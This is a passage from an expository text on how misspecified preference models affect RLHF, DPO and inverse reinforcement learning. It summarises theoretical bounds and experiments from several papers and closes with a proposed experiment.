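The cleanest way to measure the effect of structure is to vary it while keeping the data the same. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two-stage RLHF, which uses a separate reward model, with direct preference optimization when the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The paper varies whether the reward class contains the true scores and whether the policy class, the set of policies the language model can represent, contains the best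 policy. The table gives the results for unlimited data and perfect training.

| Reward class | Policy class | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true scores | Contains the best policy | Neither; both find the best policy |
| Contains the true scores | Too limited | Two-stage RLHF, or a tie |
| Too limited | Contains the best policy | Direct preference optimization, or a tie |
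| Too limited | Too limited | A tie if the two classes are equivalent; otherwise it depends on the case |

When only the policy class is too limited, two-stage RLHF learns the true scores and then finds the best policy the language model can represent. Direct preference optimization instead optimizes for the policy that best predicts the preference choices, which can be a different policy.

Suppose a weak language model can choose whether to refuse or answer a request, but not which of three answers it gives. Refusing scores 0, two of the answers score 1.2, and the third is dangerous and scores −5. Answering scores −0.87 on average, so refusing is better. But annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer a random answer to a refusal 51% of the time, because they usually see one of the good ones. If all four responses start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, two-stage RLHF produces a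 policy that refuses more than 99.9% of the time. Direct preference optimization instead lowers the refusal rate from 25% to about 16%.

When the reward class alone is too limited, the positions are reversed. The reward model loses information that the policy could have used, and the second stage can't recover it.

When both classes are equally limited, the two methods produce equally good policies from a fixed dataset, but an online version of direct preference optimization can beat both. The online version draws new pairs from the policy during training, which changes the proportions in which pairs appear. As in the reweighting test, those proportions affect the answer because the form is wrong, and the online version can shift them towards responses the policy is likely to produce.

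It is debatable whether the reward model or the policy is usually more limited in the functions it can represent. Reward models have sometimes been much smaller than the policies they train, which suggests that the reward model is more limited. An early OpenAI system, for example, had 6 billion parameters in the reward model and 175 billion in the policy. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more often the limited one. A reward model judges a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time, so at each step it has to represent how the rest of the response is likely to turn out.

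This difference matters even when both classes are large enough. In one theoretical case, the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order √(k log d / n), while the direct method's error is at least of order d/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and 1,000 comparisons, the bounds are about 0.26 and 1, ignoring constants. Because d/n falls faster as n grows, these bounds show an advantage for reward models only while data are scarce.

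Shi and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019, using an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. They limited the policy, the reward model, or both by freezing some of their layers. When only one was limited, the theory correctly predicted which method would do better. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model also learned more from small samples. When both were limited, a gap appeared that the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model. The experiments used one dataset and three random seeds, and didn't test pairwise models or models with several groups of annotators.

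### Explicit and implicit preference models

A policy trained by direct preference optimization also serves as an implicit reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compare this implicit model with an explicit reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same comparisons. They used Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model generated the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, so both reward models had the right form.

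The explicit model's predictions were closer to the true win probabilities, and it was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. The main text reports identical training settings, but the appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher for the explicit model, which may explain some of its advantage.

The researchers' explanation is that the implicit model did worse because it is too flexible. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the explicit version computes its score with a final layer of about 2,000 parameters, while the implicit version's final layer has about 103 million. When the researchers replaced the training labels with coin flips, the implicit model memorised them almost perfectly, and the explicit model stayed near chance. The implicit model did worse because it had too little data for its flexible structure and fitted noise, not because its form was wrong.

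The explicit model's probabilities can also improve direct training. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on a mixture of those probabilities and the original labels, which raised its average win rate from 63.3% to 68.0%. Iterative training reached 72.7% but took 1.7 times as long. In each of its three rounds, the policy writes new responses, the explicit model picks the best and worst, and the policy trains on those picks. On AlpacaEval 2, the mixture raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy and from 18.2% to 19.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy.

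Another experiment deliberately gave the explicit reward model the wrong form by using a language model judge to define the true preferences, which need not follow any single score. The explicit model still predicted 82.4% of these preferences correctly, compared with 68.3% for a pairwise model, which was trained to read both responses and choose between them. The policy trained with the explicit model won 77.1% of comparisons with the starting policy, and the one trained with the pairwise model won 74.8%. The pairwise model started from a different language model, Gemma 2B, so the gap can't be attributed to structure alone. But the result shows that a model with the wrong form can be more useful than a more flexible one when data are limited.

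Optimisation can badly magnify the effects of a shortage of data, as a test with noisy labels showed. When the researchers flipped 45% of the labels at random, every preference kept its direction but became ten times weaker, so learning it to the same accuracy would take roughly 100 times as many comparisons. The iteratively trained policy beat the starting policy 84% of the time with clean labels but only 17% of the time with noisy ones. Direct preference optimization, which never trained on the learned model's outputs, still won 52% of the time with the noisy labels.

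### The price of a free pairwise model

A general preference model can fit any win probabilities, so replacing a score with one might seem safe even if a score exists. Formenti and colleagues work out what it can cost. They consider K responses to one prompt, with n annotations of every pair, and assume that the true win probability is

P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ

which is a single-score model with a linear link. One estimator uses each pair's own win rate and nothing else. The other estimates each score from all K − 1 pairs that contain the response, then calculates the win probabilities from the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

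√( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) ) for the free pairwise estimator

√( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) for the score-based estimator

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 annotations per pair and 95% confidence, the first bound is 0.19 and the second is 0.10 for 10 responses. For 100 responses, they are 0.25 and 0.04. The score-based estimator does better because a comparison between A and B also helps it predict how A will do against C, and its smaller errors give the policy less to exploit.

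These are upper limits on the error, so they show that the free model has a weaker guarantee, not that it always does worse. Real pairwise models share parameters across pairs, as the embedding models described earlier do, which should reduce this disadvantage. The comparison also assumes that a score exists. When it doesn't, the score-based estimator has an error that more data can't remove, and the free model avoids it.

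In the running example, the Bradley-Terry fit is wrong by about 0.18 on every pair, however much data the developer collects. A pair's own win rate after n comparisons has a typical error of √(0.24/n) when the true probability is 0.6, and this falls below 0.18 after about eight comparisons. Getting the order right takes more data, roughly 65 comparisons of A and B for a 95% chance that A leads in the sample. With equal proportions, more data only make the Bradley-Terry fit more likely to put B first.

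### Older results on misreading choices

Researchers studied wrong assumptions about human choice before RLHF became the standard way to train language models. Much of their work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions. This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, just as reward modelling requires one about how scores lead to choices. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its value. When there are only two options and the choice has no later consequences, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

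In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last day. They ran a simulation with two models of her behavior. The first assumed that she plans well apart from random slips. After she had put the work off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The second allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Because the first model had the wrong form, more data strengthened its false conclusion until the last day.

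Steinhardt and Evans also explain why accurate prediction is weak evidence of correct values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that accounts for the goal could do worse if it gets a few details wrong. The free-link fit to the running example shows the same problem. It predicted picks far better than the Bradley-Terry fit but still put B above A. Steinhardt and Evans offer arguments and a simulation, not general theorems.

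Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later proved which wrong assumptions still lead to a reward with the right consequences, given unlimited data. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it can't be guaranteed to recover the right ranking of all policies if it has any error except in the constant that measures how random the choices are.

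The tolerance for optimal policies does not extend to pooled pairs. If the annotators in the running example chose from all three responses at once, 60% would choose A and 40% B, so a Boltzmann model would rank A first. When fitted to an equal number of choices for each pair, the same model ranks B first.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a wrong discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards, can lead any of the standard models to the wrong optimal policies. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that even a slightly wrong rate can produce an inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one, contrary to their earlier expectation. The paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. However small the error in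 the discount rate, the inferred reward is at least about 0.5 away from the true one for some rewards. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

They also proved that when the observed behaviour contains small errors, no behavioural model in which actions vary smoothly with rewards can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. One reason is that their measure of the distance between rewards ignores how strong a preference is. Someone who very slightly prefers A behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers B, but the measure treats the two as opposites. Little is at stake for either person, so confusing them is not very serious by itself. It becomes more serious if a developer then optimises hard, because a small λ turns a slight preference into a near-certain choice.

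These are worst-case results, and other work is more encouraging. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so more accurate models of people would steadily lower the limit on the reward error. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret, and that the measure of distance between rewards can be small even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

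Simulations suggest that the assumed form can matter more than how irrational people are. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 study of reward inference, simulated people with various biases. Some biases made rewards harder to infer and others made them easier, as long as the learner knew which bias was present. Assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than the differences between the biases did.

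Only part of this applies directly to language models. When annotators compare two complete responses to one prompt, the reward model doesn't need a discount rate, so it can't assume the wrong one. The discount rate matters again when they judge steps in a long task, such as whether asking a clarifying question now is worth the delay.

### When structure matters most

The form of the model is most likely to be the main problem when noise is small compared with the misfit. That requires many comparisons of each pair, or a reward model that can combine evidence from many similar prompts. A division between groups that recurs over thousands of prompts could meet this condition, because the reward model would learn the same distorted compromise each time.

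The misfit must also affect responses the policy has to choose between. Votes between related models in Chatbot Arena violate the single-score assumption, but correcting for this hardly changed the ranking. In the running example, by contrast, the misfit reverses the top two responses. The risk is greater when the pairs annotators compared differ from the responses the policy produces, since the reward model may fit those responses worst.

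Finally, the win probabilities must be enough to determine the answer the developer wants. Switching to a pairwise model fixes the running example with no new kind of data if the goal is to produce the majority's favourite, but it may make things worse if the goal is the highest average benefit, which the picks don't identify.

Existing experiments on language models don't separate these conditions well. Shi and colleagues used a small model, and Zhang and colleagues mainly compared two versions of the Bradley-Terry assumption. Both studies used models instead of human annotators. The earlier comparisons between scores and general preference models used base models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the pairwise form's advantage on RewardBench was smaller with the larger model. We can't tell from these experiments whether the advantage would disappear in a frontier model or reappear under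 stronger optimisation.

A better experiment would collect picks between every pair of several responses to each prompt and record who made each pick. The researchers would fit a single-score model, an unrestricted pairwise model and a model with separate scores for different groups, all starting from the same large language model. They would then train policies that move equally far from the reference policy, and repeat the experiment with more data and with different proportions of pairs. If the single-score policy stopped changing as data was added but still changed with the proportions, the model's form would be the cause. If the policies became more alike as data was added, the earlier differences would have come mostly from estimation error. With three responses per prompt and 100 picks per pair, 1,000 prompts would require 300,000 picks, about a sixth as many as the Arena votes Bakshi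 and colleagues analysed.
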